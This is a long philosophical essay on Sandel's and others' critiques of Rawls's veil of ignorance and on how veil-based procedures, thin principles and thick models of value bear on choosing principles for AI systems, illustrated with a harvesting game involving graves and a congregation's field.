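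Kymlicka also denies that choosing is what makes a life valuable. If it were, someone who had chosen a spouse 20 times would be better off in that respect than someone who had married once and had no reason to reconsider. Kymlicka says that he writes because some things are worth saying, and that freedom is valuable because it lets him say them. This answers Sandel's charge that liberals care more about a person's capacity to choose than about what she chooses.

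Sandel concedes a good deal to this view. In the 1984 essay he says he can distance himself from his history by reflecting on it, but that the distance is "always precarious and provisional". Kymlicka could agree with that. They still disagree about how a person should understand her own reflection. Sandel tends to describe it as discovering what her attachments already mean, whereas Kymlicka stresses that she may end up rejecting them.

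Kymlicka's reply defends liberalism better than it defends the full veil. A woman who questions her Catholicism can judge it by her other commitments, but a party in the original position does not know any of her commitments. Being able to question any one commitment does not mean being able to set them all aside at once. To defend the full veil, Rawls also has to rely on his claim that the original position is only a device, so people keep their commitments and merely stop using them as premises. Kymlicka's argument is more useful for explaining why the parties would protect people's freedom to change their minds, even if most people never expect to use it.

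The parties can also protect a tie that is hidden from them, since they still know that people have such ties. Sandel discusses one such tie, sabbath observance, using *Thornton v. Caldor*, a 1985 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law that entitled employees who observed a sabbath to take that day off. Justice O'Connor reasoned that all employees would value the right to choose their day off. Sandel objects that religion fixes the day for sabbath observers, so the law let them perform a duty rather than giving them an extra choice.

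Rosen, who tends to think the court was right, replies that an unbeliever may feel just as obliged to spend Sunday with his family. It is also not obvious that a football fan should lose his Saturdays because he chose what he cares about. But Rosen adds that a liberal could also side with the sabbath observers, either by treating their duty as a burden they did not choose or by giving weight to how much the day matters to them. Parties behind a full veil could consider all these arguments, since they would know that some people have sabbaths and that they might turn out to be sabbath observers themselves.

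### Whether the parties make an agreement

Sandel doubts that the parties in the original position can make an agreement in the ordinary sense. People bargain because they want different things, and they argue because they see things differently. The veil removes these differences, which is why Rawls lets one party's choice stand for everyone's. Sandel concludes that the original position in effect contains only one person, who works out what its conditions imply instead of making a contract. If so, that person discovers the principles, and nobody has consented to them.

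Rawls accepts much of this in 1985. He says that the agreement is hypothetical and so cannot bind anyone, and that the original position is a means of "public reflection and self-clarification". He had wanted the argument to be as close to a deduction as possible. If a principle follows from the conditions, its authority comes from the reasons for those conditions rather than from anyone's promise.

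The idea of an agreement still affects the reasoning. The parties may agree only to principles they could honour, so even someone working through the argument alone has to ask whether a person in the worst position could live with the result. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's satisfactions does not have to ask this. But someone reasoning alone may misjudge what other people could live with. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups of five students could correct one another because their veil hid only their positions and left them with different beliefs. They could therefore reach a real agreement, which is impossible behind a full veil.

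### Sharing the fruits of talent

Sandel makes another argument about the difference principle. Rawls holds that nobody deserves the talents they were born with, and that talented people may gain from their luck only on terms that also help the less lucky. Partisan Review quotes Rawls as saying that people who adopt the difference principle agree to treat the distribution of talents as "a common asset".

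Suppose a surgeon earns a high income because she was born with unusually steady hands. Sandel points out that even if she does not deserve the income, it does not follow that her society does. If she has the talent by accident, it is just as much an accident that someone in her country has it, so she could fairly ask why her fellow citizens should benefit from it.

Sandel thinks we could answer her only by pointing to a prior moral tie. She would have to see the others as members of a community that is part of her own identity. Without such a tie, the difference principle uses her as a means to other people's ends, which is what Rawls accuses utilitarians of doing. But the unencumbered self has no such ties, so Sandel concludes that Rawls cannot keep both the difference principle and his picture of the person.

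Rawls can answer the surgeon without appealing to a constitutive community. He starts from the idea of society as a fair system of cooperation that people are born into. The surgeon's hands earn her a high income only because other people trained her, built the hospital and do the work that enables patients to pay. She therefore already has a relationship with these people, and the question is what terms would be fair to both sides. Also, when Rawls calls the distribution of talents a common asset, he means the fact that people have different talents, not the surgeon's hands.

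This reply explains why people who cooperate owe one another fair terms. It does not show that the terms must give as much as possible to the worst-off, since a guaranteed minimum might also be fair. It also offers little to people who cannot take part. In 1985 Rawls set aside disabilities so severe that they prevent someone from cooperating fully in society. Someone who sees a severely disabled neighbour as one of her own people has a reason to help him that does not depend on what he can contribute.

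Sandel's argument is stronger when he asks what would motivate people to share. In the 1984 essay he describes Americans as "more entangled, but less attached, than ever before". He argues that the welfare state makes them depend on one another without giving them the common identity that would make its demands tolerable. He sketches the history behind this claim but offers little evidence that a lack of common identity caused the discontent.

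The experiments by Faillo and colleagues give Sandel limited support, since newcomers were less likely to follow a group's rule for dividing money. But the people who had made the agreement together were willing to comply, although they had no deep connection to one another. Ties much weaker than the ones Sandel describes can apparently be enough for people to comply, at least when little is at stake.

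### Sandel's rejoinder in 1998

Sandel did not withdraw his claims about the self after Rawls's reply. In *Democracy's Discontent* (1996), he still argues that the unencumbered self influences American law and politics as a whole. Richard Dagger, who had criticised this part of the book, complains in *Rejoinder to Michael Sandel* (online 2015) that Sandel's published response neither accepted nor rejected the criticisms. But in a new chapter for the 1998 edition of *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice*, Sandel argues without relying on a theory of the self. In a passage that Rosen quotes, he grants that *Political Liberalism* frees the priority of right from "controversies about the nature of the self", but thinks it is now vulnerable for other reasons.

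Sandel (1997) says in *The Constitution of the Procedural Republic* that bracketing moral and religious questions has a clear appeal in a society where people disagree about so many of them and the law can impose some people's values on others. Kymlicka, in an excerpt that Farrelly also reprints, gives a practical reason for the state not to rank ways of life: people who fail to persuade others that theirs is valuable may lose followers, but the state does not act against them. He admits that liberals have not shown that discussion outside the state works well, just as their critics have not shown that political discussion would work better.

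Sandel replies that bracketing may be unreasonable when the question at stake is a moral one. For example, if the Catholic Church is right that a foetus has the same moral status as a child, then abortion wrongs a child. Anyone who says that politics should set the Church's teaching aside must make a moral argument, either that the teaching is false or that tolerance and women's equality matter more even if it is true.

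Sandel's other example is the debate between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas in 1858. Douglas wanted national politics to take no position on the morality of slavery and to let each territory decide for itself. Lincoln replied that setting the question aside made sense only if slavery was not the great wrong he believed it to be.

Rawls can argue, without relying on any religious doctrine, that slavery is wrong because it violates the freedom and equality of citizens. Sandel answers that this ideal is part of American political culture today but was much less secure in the 1850s, when the Constitution protected slaveholders. Many abolitionists attacked slavery on religious grounds, and they would have had a weaker case if they had used only ideas that their political culture already accepted.

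Both examples are disputes about who counts. The parties in the original position choose for a set of people, and somebody has to decide who belongs to that set before the reasoning can start. If Lincoln's opponents leave enslaved people out, reasoning behind the veil cannot correct the omission, nor can it settle whether a foetus belongs in the set. Sandel therefore shows that a veil cannot replace moral argument about who counts, but not that people who already recognise one another as equals are wrong to bracket their disagreements about how to live. Bracketing is easiest to defend when the disagreement is about how people should live their own lives.

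Sandel also argues that people disagree about justice as well as about the good. Libertarians reject the difference principle, and many have thought about it as carefully as Rawls's supporters have. If reasonable disagreement is a reason to keep religious doctrines out of basic political principles, it seems to be a reason to keep the difference principle out too. Rawls can partly answer this, because a state can decline to say which religion is true but cannot avoid having some system of property and taxation. This shows that a choice is necessary, but not that the difference principle is the right one. Almost none of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose maximin, so disagreement about distribution does not end when people do not know their own interests.

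Giving up bracketing would also carry risks, especially for people with unpopular convictions. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Sandel's republican alternative uses political and economic institutions to cultivate virtue in citizens, and gives personal morality a larger part in politics than liberalism does. A member of a small religious group may dislike having to set her faith aside in politics, but she may object more if the majority doesn't have to set aside its own.

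### Persons and procedures

Two of the three premises hold. Real people have constitutive attachments, as Rawls accepts, and an unencumbered self by definition cannot have them. The remaining premise, which connects this self to the priority of right, fails because people can give the right priority for reasons of fairness or religion while regarding their attachments as part of who they are. Without that premise, Sandel can still say that the description of the parties leaves out much of what matters to real people. But every model leaves something out, so he has to show that this omission makes the principles worse.

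The phrase "unencumbered self" combines two separate claims. One is that people's attachments partly make them who they are. The other is about what a good procedure may ignore. A judge may regard her church as part of who she is and still think she should ignore her membership when she divides an estate between two strangers. Conversely, someone may think people choose their tastes in books freely and still object if a town stocks its library without asking what anyone likes to read.

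Only the claim about procedures matters for choosing AI principles. A team can use a veil for this purpose without a theory of the self, so refuting such a theory would not discredit the team's results. A critic has to show that the veil hides a good reason for or against the principle. This is difficult with the position-only veil in the harvesting game, because being assigned a dense field is not a good reason to direct the AI's help towards dense fields. Gabriel's proposal is more vulnerable to this criticism because it would also hide people's moral and religious beliefs.

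How much this matters depends on what the AI will do. Suppose people are choosing principles for a system that advises dying hospital patients. They should not know whether they are rich or poor, or which illness they have. If they also do not know their religion, they may well decide that the system should respect each patient's beliefs, and people of many faiths could accept that.

But they also have to decide whether the system may ever help a patient end her life. Some people think this is for the patient alone to decide, and others think it is gravely wrong even when she asks for it. A chooser who sets both views aside may say that the system should do what the patient wants. To say so, she has to judge that respecting the patient's choice matters more than avoiding what others believe is a grave wrong, which is a moral question that the veil does not settle.

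## What the procedure leaves out: particular goods and thin principles

A critic can object to choosing principles behind a veil without relying on Sandel's claims about the self. Many of the things people care about most are particular goods. A mother values this child and a congregation values this chapel, and neither would accept a replacement of the same kind. Principles that don't mention such goods may be fair and still give an AI system no guidance about them.

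### Two ways to lose an attachment

Rawls's full veil hides people's own attachments from them. A woman behind it knows that people bury their dead and often care where, but not whether she has a grave to visit. Weidinger and colleagues let their participants keep this knowledge but gave them a choice that didn't involve their attachments. A participant still knew where her parents were buried, but all anyone could gain under either principle was trees, each of which was worth money.

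These omissions need different remedies. Even if the participant had known everything about herself, she could not have voted to protect a grave, because that option was not on the list. If it were, someone behind a full veil could vote for it, because she knows enough about human beings to see why they might want it. In this respect the harvesting game excluded attachments more completely than Rawls did.

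Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, suggest viewing a moral principle as a requirement to exclude certain kinds of information. A utilitarian needs to know only how much utility each person has, so people matter only in the way that petrol tanks matter to someone adding up a country's fuel consumption. Sen and Williams add that Kantian theories, including Rawls's, also neglect people's attachments.

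Their suggestion gives the complaint about thin principles a more exact meaning. A principle is thin if very little information about people's lives can change what it recommends. In the harvesting game, let xᵢ be the number of trees that player *i* has at the end. Given how the players start, both principles compare the AI's possible actions only by the resulting list

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄).

If two situations have the same starting harvests and the same possible lists, the AI must do the same thing in both, however else the fields differ.

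The researchers had sound reasons to use a single, countable good. It let them check that participants understood the options, and it kept disputes about value from obscuring the effect of the veil. Leaving out other goods matters when someone applies the result to a system that deals with them.

### A burial ground and a shared field

The four fields in the earlier example yield 2, 4, 10 and 12 trees without help, and the AI can add either 2 trees to the yield of each of the two sparsest or 5 to that of each of the two densest. Suppose the sparsest field belongs to a family of four, and the only extra trees the AI could cut there stand over their grandparents' graves. The densest belongs to a congregation of 30, who harvest it together by hand one day each autumn and then share a meal. The other two fields have one owner each.

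| | Family with the graves | Second field | Third field | Congregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Worst-off principle | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Maximising principle | 2 | 4 | 15 | 17 |

Under the worst-off principle, the AI cuts down the trees over the graves. The family's harvest doubles, which is proportionally more than anyone else gains. Under the maximising principle, the AI brings in the congregation's whole harvest before its members arrive. They end up with 5 more trees but no harvesting left to do together. Both groups might have welcomed a different kind of help, but the table doesn't record what they lost.

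The table also treats each field as one player. Per person, the family starts with 0.5 trees and the congregation with 0.4, so the people with the densest field are the poorest. The congregation might reject this calculation too, since its members don't divide the harvest into shares. Anyone applying the worst-off principle must first decide whether the congregation counts as one player, as 30, or as something the principle was not designed for.

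One could try to include the graves by valuing them in trees. If the family considers them worth 100 trees, it starts with 102, more than anyone else, and an AI that follows the worst-off principle stops helping it and turns to the fields with 4 and 10 trees. The family with the fewest trees loses its priority because it cares about its dead. Under the maximising principle, the graves are safe only until the AI can gain more than 100 trees by clearing them, perhaps to make a road to the other fields. The family may also refuse to value the graves in trees at all.

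A better solution is a rule that the AI should help the most disadvantaged, but only in ways they accept. The AI would then leave the graves alone and still treat the family as poor. People could choose this rule behind either kind of veil, if someone had put it on the list. It would not settle everything, because a daughter who needs the money might want the trees cut while her uncle refuses.

### Whether primary goods favour some ways of life

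Rawls's primary goods cover far more than trees. Freedom of conscience and association protect the congregation's worship, and property rights would probably protect the graves. But in 1973 the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz argued that even this list suits some lives better than others.

In *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Piper summarises arguments by Schwartz and Nagel. Schwartz objected to the assumption that the parties want more primary goods rather than less. She thought it would help produce a society built on a preference for more wealth, which someone who turned out to be a socialist could not accept. Nagel argued that the idea of primary goods favours individualistic lives over those that depend on particular relationships between people. The parties might therefore commit themselves to institutions that violate their deepest convictions.

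The objection is strongest for ways of life that need other people to take part. People can turn down goods they do not want, so a member of the congregation can refuse a better-paid job. But she cannot save the harvest day by herself if everyone else takes a better-paid job.

Piper thinks these critics all assume that the parties are mature people who remember entering the original position and later discover who they are. Rawls's claim that the original position is only a device would undermine this assumption, since nobody ever makes that discovery. But an actual socialist who was never a party to the original position can still complain that her society's institutions make her way of life harder than a stockbroker's.

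Rawls defended the list in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", a chapter in Sen and Williams's book. He argued that people with opposed aims need roughly the same means to pursue them. The list therefore does not depend on aims that everyone shares, and he allowed that there may be few or none.

The list also has a practical advantage, because it is possible to find out whether the law protects a form of worship, and roughly what people earn, without examining anyone's state of mind. Nobody can measure how much the graves matter to the family, and if an AI system gave more help to people who reported deeper attachments, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

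This is a good defence of the list as a public standard, but it does not show that the list is equally useful to everyone. Rawls claims only that his institutions leave room for a sufficiently wide range of worthwhile lives. A monastery can do well under them, since it mainly needs some income and the freedom to keep its own rules. People who want to use their own language in shops, courts and schools also need strangers to speak it. Nagel and Schwartz are right that the list serves these people less well. It is harder to say whether this is unfair, since institutions designed around a shared way of life would burden anyone who wanted to leave it.

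Rawls also holds people responsible for their aims. He imagines one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines, and says the second should not have a larger income. He applies the same reasoning to "long-standing sentiments and commitments", which do not by themselves give anyone a claim on social resources. His example is religious toleration, which gives no weight to how strongly one person opposes another's faith.

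The example is persuasive because the intolerant person wants to control how others live. The family in the harvesting example only wants the AI to leave some trees standing, which takes nothing from the other fields. Rawls's argument works against people who demand extra resources or power over others because they feel strongly, but it gives no reason to override someone's wish to be left alone.

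Rawls limits the use of primary goods to questions about the basic structure of society. He points out that we choose birthday presents using intimate knowledge of a friend, that doctors consider medical need, and that teachers may consider how hard a pupil has tried. Much of what people ask of AI systems resembles what they ask of a doctor, a teacher or a friend. Someone who adapts the difference principle for an AI tutor therefore cannot rely on Rawls's defence of primary goods, and needs a separate argument that comparing shares is the right way to think about tutoring.

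### Goods with shared meanings

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer rejects the search for one list of goods and one rule for distributing them. He argues that people create goods together and give them meanings, and that the just way to distribute a good depends on what it means to those who share it. If people understand medical care as treatment for illness, it should go to the ill rather than to whoever pays most. Even bread has several meanings, since it can be food, the body of Christ, or part of a Sabbath meal. Walzer thinks any list broad enough to fit every society would be too abstract to help distribute actual goods.

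On this view, the AI in the example makes its mistake before it compares anyone's harvest, because it treats a burial ground as a supply of timber. Giving priority to the worst-off may be a good rule for distributing timber, but nobody would use it to redistribute graves from families with many ancestors to families with few.

Shared meanings can also be unjust. Walzer accepts that very unequal shares could be just in a caste society whose members really shared its understanding of goods. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that justice should let us criticise such a society, and that Walzer's approach gives no answer when people disagree about what a good means. Both objections are serious. A veil helps with the first, because someone who might belong to the lowest caste has a strong reason to question meanings that justify that caste's position. An AI system needs to know what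 a good means to people, but that meaning alone should not determine who gets it.

In "Irreducibly Social Goods", Charles Taylor argues that there are goods nobody can have alone. He thinks a culture is one, because the things people value within it, such as a joke or a gesture of respect, exist only because others understand them. Friendship is another, since part of what each friend values is that the friendship is shared. A town's dam also cannot protect one house without protecting its neighbours, but its value is just the sum of what it does for each resident.

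The congregation's harvest day is a good of this kind. If an organiser delivered the same meal to each member's home and played them the same hymns, they would not have had a harvest day. An AI could not divide up the day and give it to whoever has least, even though, as an economist might point out, its loss may still appear in each member's utility because they all enjoyed taking part. The AI can only help the practice continue or make it harder to keep going.

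Such goods can also disappear without anyone appearing to lose. An AI translator might let speakers of a small language deal with every office and shop in the national language. Each of them would save time, and those who spoke the national language worst would gain most, so the translator would do well under both the worst-off and the maximising principles. Fifty years later, there may be nobody left to talk to in the small language, even though no single use of the translator caused this.

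Taylor's argument does not give a group authority over its members. The congregation could keep its harvest day going by shaming anyone who stays away, and the day would still be a social good. Someone who might turn out to be the one staying away has reason to want the group's members protected from it, as well as the group itself protected.

### Protecting attachments that nobody can name

People behind a full veil could protect the graves without knowing whose they are, just as the parties can protect religious freedom without knowing their own faith. They might choose a rule that an AI system may not disturb a place where people have buried their dead unless the family agrees. The rule contains no proper names, so it satisfies Rawls's condition that principles be general. The particular family and field need to be identified only when someone applies the rule. General principles can therefore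 protect particular goods, as long as whoever applies them can find out what those goods are.

Kymlicka wants to add cultural membership to the list of primary goods. *Political Liberalism, Cultural Membership, and the Family* (Mallon 1999) explains his argument that people decide how to live by considering the roles and stories that their language and history make available. Someone without a secure culture therefore has trouble forming or revising a conception of the good, and the parties already want to protect those abilities.

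Callan (2016) reports Kymlicka's claim that recent liberal philosophers already treat a secure cultural setting as a primary good without acknowledging it. This is easy to do in a majority culture, which nobody has to work to keep. Kymlicka also argued that most people's self-respect depends on their cultural membership. According to Spinner-Halev's *Uncertain Theoretical Foundations of Cultural Rights*, this argument becomes less important in Kymlicka's later book *Multicultural Citizenship*.

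Kymlicka's proposal improves the list, but it protects less than many people want. Mallon points out that it justifies protecting a "context of choice" rather than any particular tradition. Suppose a girl grows up entirely in English, though her grandparents speak a dying language and wanted to pass it on to her. She has a secure culture and plenty of options, so on Kymlicka's argument she may lack nothing. The argument gives a strong reason to support a minority culture while people depend on it, but a much weaker one to keep it alive once their descendants have joined another.

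*Liberalism, Primary Goods, and National Educational Standards* (Howell, 1998) discusses two Canadian cases that test these limits. Kymlicka wrote about aboriginal peoples who restrict property rights to limit commercial development, and Taylor wrote about Quebec's restrictions on English-language signs and access to English-language schooling. Howell considers whether these groups could defend their restrictions behind a veil by arguing that justice requires preserving cultures, whichever culture one belongs to.

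He sees two difficulties. Rawls would not let the state give special treatment to a way of life that is failing to attract support. And if a supposedly neutral argument persuades voters only where the group is a majority, its claim to neutrality looks like rhetoric. The voting pattern is weak evidence, since members of a secure majority may reject a sound argument because they have never had to worry about losing their language. A more serious problem is that these policies limit what individuals may do. A person behind the veil might be a French speaker in Quebec or an English-speaking shopkeeper there, and must find a rule she could accept in either position.

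Mallon also argues that some institutions cannot pass on a culture at all. The family is a problem for Rawls because parents give their children very unequal starts in life, so equality of opportunity seems to favour raising children in public institutions. Mallon replies that passing on a culture means teaching its ideals as mostly true. He argues that a state cannot do this if it may act only on reasons acceptable to people of many faiths, so a just society needs families to do it.

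The same reasoning would apply to an AI tutor that has to stay neutral between faiths. It could explain what the congregation believes about the dead, but it could not raise a child in that belief. This is a reason for the tutor to leave room for parents and congregations, not for it to preach.

### When a thin principle is enough

If an AI system has to divide a relief fund, it can apply the worst-off principle once someone has decided how to measure need. A thin principle works well for money because people can spend money on the particular things they value. The family, for example, could use its share to look after the graves.

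Many requests to AI systems do not involve distributing anything. The principle of prioritizing the worst-off does not help a man who has to write his father's obituary and may ask whether to mention a brother the family no longer speaks to. It would give some guidance to an archive that asks an AI system which recordings of endangered languages to restore first, but the most disadvantaged group could be the poorest speakers, the speakers of the language with the fewest recordings, or the people who find it hardest to visit the archive.

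A principle can reasonably leave some questions open, just as tax law does not tell people how to mourn. In discussing schools, Howell argues that justice requires uniform standards for what every citizen needs, such as reading and arithmetic, while regions may differ over optional subjects that reflect their views of a good life. AI systems could similarly follow common rules on safety and access to essential services, with local choices about much else. But some goods fall on both sides of this division. Every child needs to learn to read, for example, but regions may differ over which language schools should teach reading in.

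The danger is that something else will fill the gap, usually whatever is easiest to measure. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Gabriel, describe how this happens on social media. A user wants meaningful connection, but the recommendation system records engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Nobody keeps track of what the user wanted, even though people at each stage may be doing their jobs well.

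Alignment research often has a similar gap. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed et al., 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. It reports that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. It classes the account of values as "thin" (purely instrumental and calculative) in 66% of the papers and "thick" (describing values in their social setting) in only 3%.

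The figures for thin and thick accounts are unreliable because the raters agreed on this question only 52.8% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, barely better than chance. They agreed 85.5% of the time about whether a paper relied on preferences. Smart and colleagues also drew their sample from papers that cited four influential works, including the main early papers on training AI systems with human preferences, so it probably contained many papers that use preferences. The study is good evidence about that line of research but weaker evidence about the whole field.

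### What a thicker description would contain

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people value and why. They contrast these with two common approaches. One is to record only preferences, such as a person's choice of A over B. The other is to write values as ordinary text, such as an instruction to be helpful, and rely on a language model to interpret it.

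In the harvesting example, a record of preferences would show that the family chose 2 trees over 4. This could mean that they dislike timber, distrust the AI or made a mistake. A thick description would explain that they keep the trees because the graves are beneath them, and that tending the graves is part of how they honour their grandparents. It would also include who shares this practice. Edelman and colleagues give the example of bowing, which in some places constitutes showing respect and is not a means to a further benefit.

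They also want a model to distinguish real changes in values from drift. If the family decides after long discussion that their grandparents would have wanted the trees sold to pay for a child's education, they have reconsidered what honouring them requires. If they sell because an app has reminded them every day what the timber is worth, they may simply have given in. A list of preferences would record the same change in both cases.

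With this information, an AI could apply the worst-off principle much more sensibly. It would see that cutting down the trees does not help the family, and might offer to clear the paths between the graves instead. The principle would not have to change, because the missing piece was a good account of what counts as help.

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Someone also has to decide what counts as a value, and that choice can exclude people. In one of their examples, about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, they want to avoid collecting "ideological blanket statements", such as "pro-life" and "follow Biblical teachings". They prefer to ask what people would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind, supportive or compassionate.

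Translating what people say into general values may reveal agreement that slogans hide. But some Christians deeply value following the Bible, and they would consider kindness a poor summary of that value. The summary is thin because most people, of any faith or none, could accept that an AI system should be kind. A method designed to capture what people value can therefore lose the source of authority that makes those values theirs, in this case the Bible. Procedures that gather particular values have to guard against this loss when they translate people's answers.

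A thick description does not settle conflicts either. Suppose the congregation can reach its field only by a path across the burial ground, and the family wants the path closed. An AI system could understand perfectly what the harvest day and the graves mean to each side and still need a rule to decide between them. People might reasonably choose that rule without knowing whether they belonged to the family or the congregation, but they would need to know what each side stood to lose.

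## Whose standpoint remains when identity is set aside

Someone choosing a rule for the family with the graves and the congregation has to work out what each side stands to lose, and she will rely on the assumptions she already holds, even if she doesn't know which side she is on. Critics therefore charge that principles chosen behind a veil are unrepresentative. They make three claims: that people cannot forget who they are, so their assumptions still influence their choices; that the supposedly general standpoint belongs to whoever society treats as normal; and that researchers have put the question only to a narrow group. These problems need different remedies, since a wider sample, for instance, would not fix a badly framed question.

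### Whether people can set aside what they know

One can keep a fact out of a decision by withholding it from the person deciding or by asking her to ignore it. The harvesting game did not tell participants which field was theirs, but Gabriel's full veil would have to rely mostly on asking people to ignore what they know.

*Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) reviews attempts to protect decisions from information that might distort them, mostly by withholding it. Orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen have hired more women. American criminal courts generally keep a defendant's record from influencing the verdict, although it strongly affects the sentence. Some people withhold facts from themselves. After German reunification, some East Germans chose not to read their secret police files because they did not want to turn against an informer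 whose reasons they might never learn.

These cases do not test whether people can ignore something they already know. The closest evidence in the review is an experiment in which people who saw an adviser's numerical estimate before making their own tended to build it into their answer, and did not seem to correct for its influence. They then had more confidence in the adviser than people who had made their own estimate first. If people cannot discount a number they have just read, telling them to set aside a lifelong faith seems unlikely to work, though the two tasks are very different.

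In the ventilator experiments by Huang and her co-authors, imagining an equal chance of being either patient changed older participants' answers, although they knew their own age. Imagining another position can evidently counteract self-interest somewhat, even when people know who they are.

Assumptions about how the world works are harder to counteract. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) acknowledge in *Choosing Justice* that participants in their income experiments still knew their identities, talents and social standing. One participant said, "I'm planning to be making a hell of a lot of money", although future salaries did not affect the payment at stake. Another argued that the best-off countries are those whose governments leave incomes alone. A third wanted to support only widows, orphans and people unable to look after themselves.

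Even a full veil might not exclude the last two arguments, because people behind it keep their general knowledge and can easily mistake a contested belief about why people are poor for part of that knowledge.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that participants' backgrounds did not significantly predict which principle their group chose. This is reassuring, but the test was not very sensitive. It treated each group of five as a unit, and 78% of the groups chose a guaranteed minimum, so there was little variation to explain. Participants' attitudes to redistribution did predict the choice, though only slightly.

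### The standpoint of whoever counts as normal

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political theorist Iris Marion Young argues that the ideal of impartiality asks people to abstract from their situations, feelings and differences until only one point of view is left. She thinks nobody can do this, so the view treated as impartial is usually that of privileged groups, whose experience already sets the standard for everyone else. For example, an office without ramps or maternity leave may seem neutral to people who can climb stairs and never get pregnant, and changes that would let others work there may seem like special favours.

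This can happen without a prejudiced chooser, as it did with a medical algorithm that Hertwig and colleagues describe. The algorithm identified high-risk patients for extra care. It had no information about race and used past spending on patients' care to measure their health. But Black patients had had less access to care, so less had been spent on them. The algorithm therefore gave them lower risk scores than equally ill White patients.

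People behind a veil could have approved this system in good faith. They might have agreed that the sickest patients should come first and accepted spending as a sensible measure of sickness. Not knowing their own race would have given them a reason to ask whether the measure was fair to everyone, but to answer that, they would also have needed to know about unequal access to care.

The philosopher Seyla Benhabib makes a different objection to the veil. Her essay "The Generalized and the Concrete Other" (1987) distinguishes seeing someone as a generalized other, a rational being with the same rights and duties as oneself, from seeing them as a concrete other, an individual with a particular history, identity and emotional life. Rawls wants the parties to consider every position, but behind a full veil nothing distinguishes them from one another. Benhabib argues that nobody can take up another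 person's standpoint if there is no distinct other person.

Benhabib adds that we often cannot tell whether two moral situations are alike without knowing the histories of the people in them. Suppose two women ask an AI system whether they should take in their ageing fathers. The requests look the same until one woman mentions that her father abandoned her when she was five. Benhabib still supports moral principles that apply to everyone, but she wants people to reach them through actual dialogue, in which they can describe their own needs.

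The philosopher Charles Mills thought the problem lies in the society the parties imagine. In "'Ideal Theory' as Ideology" (2005), he criticised philosophers who work out justice for an idealised society and say little about actual oppression. Rawls mainly asks what a just society would be like if everyone complied with its principles, which leaves open how to repair a society built partly on slavery and conquest. Mills thought this omission suits people who have benefited from that history.

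The harvesting game has no history either, since the software assigned the fields by lottery. Suppose instead that some players had sparse fields because their neighbours' grandparents had driven their grandparents off the better land. Those players might want the land back rather than an AI that brings them a few more trees. Neither principle in the experiment would let them express that preference, and a participant who didn't know about the seizure would have no reason to think an option was missing.

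Mills nevertheless found a use for the veil. In *Contract and Domination* (2007), which he wrote with Carole Pateman, he has the parties choose principles of corrective justice for a society with a history of racial domination. They know this history but not whether they will belong to the group that suffered under it. His version keeps the ignorance that stops people from favouring themselves but changes what they know about their society.

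### Thinking from each position in turn

Susan Moller Okin agreed that Rawls had taken a male standpoint for granted. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), she pointed out that his original list of hidden facts did not include sex. He had also treated the parties as heads of families, which made it easy to overlook injustice inside the household, such as an unequal division of unpaid work. But she thought the veil, properly used, could expose these mistakes.

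On Okin's reading, a person behind the veil has to think as each person she might turn out to be, one after another, rather than as nobody in particular. When she considers rules for divorce, she must ask how they would look to a husband with a good salary, to a wife who gave up her job to bring up their children, and to the children. Okin illustrates this with a cartoon in which three elderly male judges look down to find that they are pregnant, and one suggests reconsidering a decision. The judges still know they are men, but they now have a reason to find out how their ruling affects women.

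Okin's reply answers much of Benhabib's objection because it brings concrete others back into the reasoning. It also means that people behind the veil need to know more about particular lives than they would for an ordinary decision. A rich man who knows he will stay rich can ignore how poor people live, but if he might turn out to be poor, he needs to understand their lives.

One participant in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments compared guests at a hotel in Ocean City, a Maryland resort, with people living in poverty nine miles from a condominium there, and observed that the two groups would want different principles. The participant reasoned that maximising the average would give everyone an incentive but no protection, and so settled on a floor. The comparison was much more informative than one between two unlabelled bars on a chart, because the participant knew something about both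 ways of life.

*Shipwrecked with John Rawls* (2020) reports a classroom simulation in which students divided scarce resources among a varied group of characters. Students who did not know which character was theirs tended to support the most vulnerable, so that nearly all the characters could survive and thrive. This suggests that a veil can work when the positions belong to distinct characters rather than anonymous income classes. But simulated characters cannot object if a student misunderstands their needs.

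Okin saw this limit too. She doubted that men brought up in a society divided by gender could fully take on women's points of view, and thought women had to help develop the theory themselves. Frohlich and Oppenheimer make a similar complaint about Rawls and Harsanyi, doubting that one person can appreciate other people's values and experiences well enough to predict what a diverse group would agree on. Okin's version of the veil therefore works best when the choosers can hear from people in many positions, so it matters whom researchers have asked.

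### Who has taken part

Weidinger and colleagues recruited UK residents who were fluent in English and had completed at least 200 earlier studies on Prolific. Participants' median age range was 35 to 44, and about 58% were women. The article gives no breakdown by religion, ethnicity or income. These criteria excluded anyone who had never done paid research online and anyone who depends on a benefits office's AI system because she reads little English.

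The sample is too narrow to safely assume that a majority elsewhere would choose the principle that prioritizes the worst-off, but this does not undermine the comparison between the two conditions. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that different demographic groups might endorse different principles, but are encouraged by veil-of-ignorance experiments in other countries.

The best comparison is between Poland and North America, because researchers used the same basic procedure in both places. Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991), in *Principles of Distributive Justice*, repeated the experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer's team with Polish students. Most groups again agreed to maximise average income above a guaranteed minimum, while individuals ranked Rawls's principle lowest. Frohlich and Oppenheimer report that 9 of 12 Polish groups chose the guaranteed minimum, compared with all 14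 North American groups tested under similar conditions. They found this agreement even though the Polish students differed from the North Americans in finances, ambitions and attitudes to minorities, and were more likely to think that lifetime income depends on luck.

But the Polish groups chose much higher floors.

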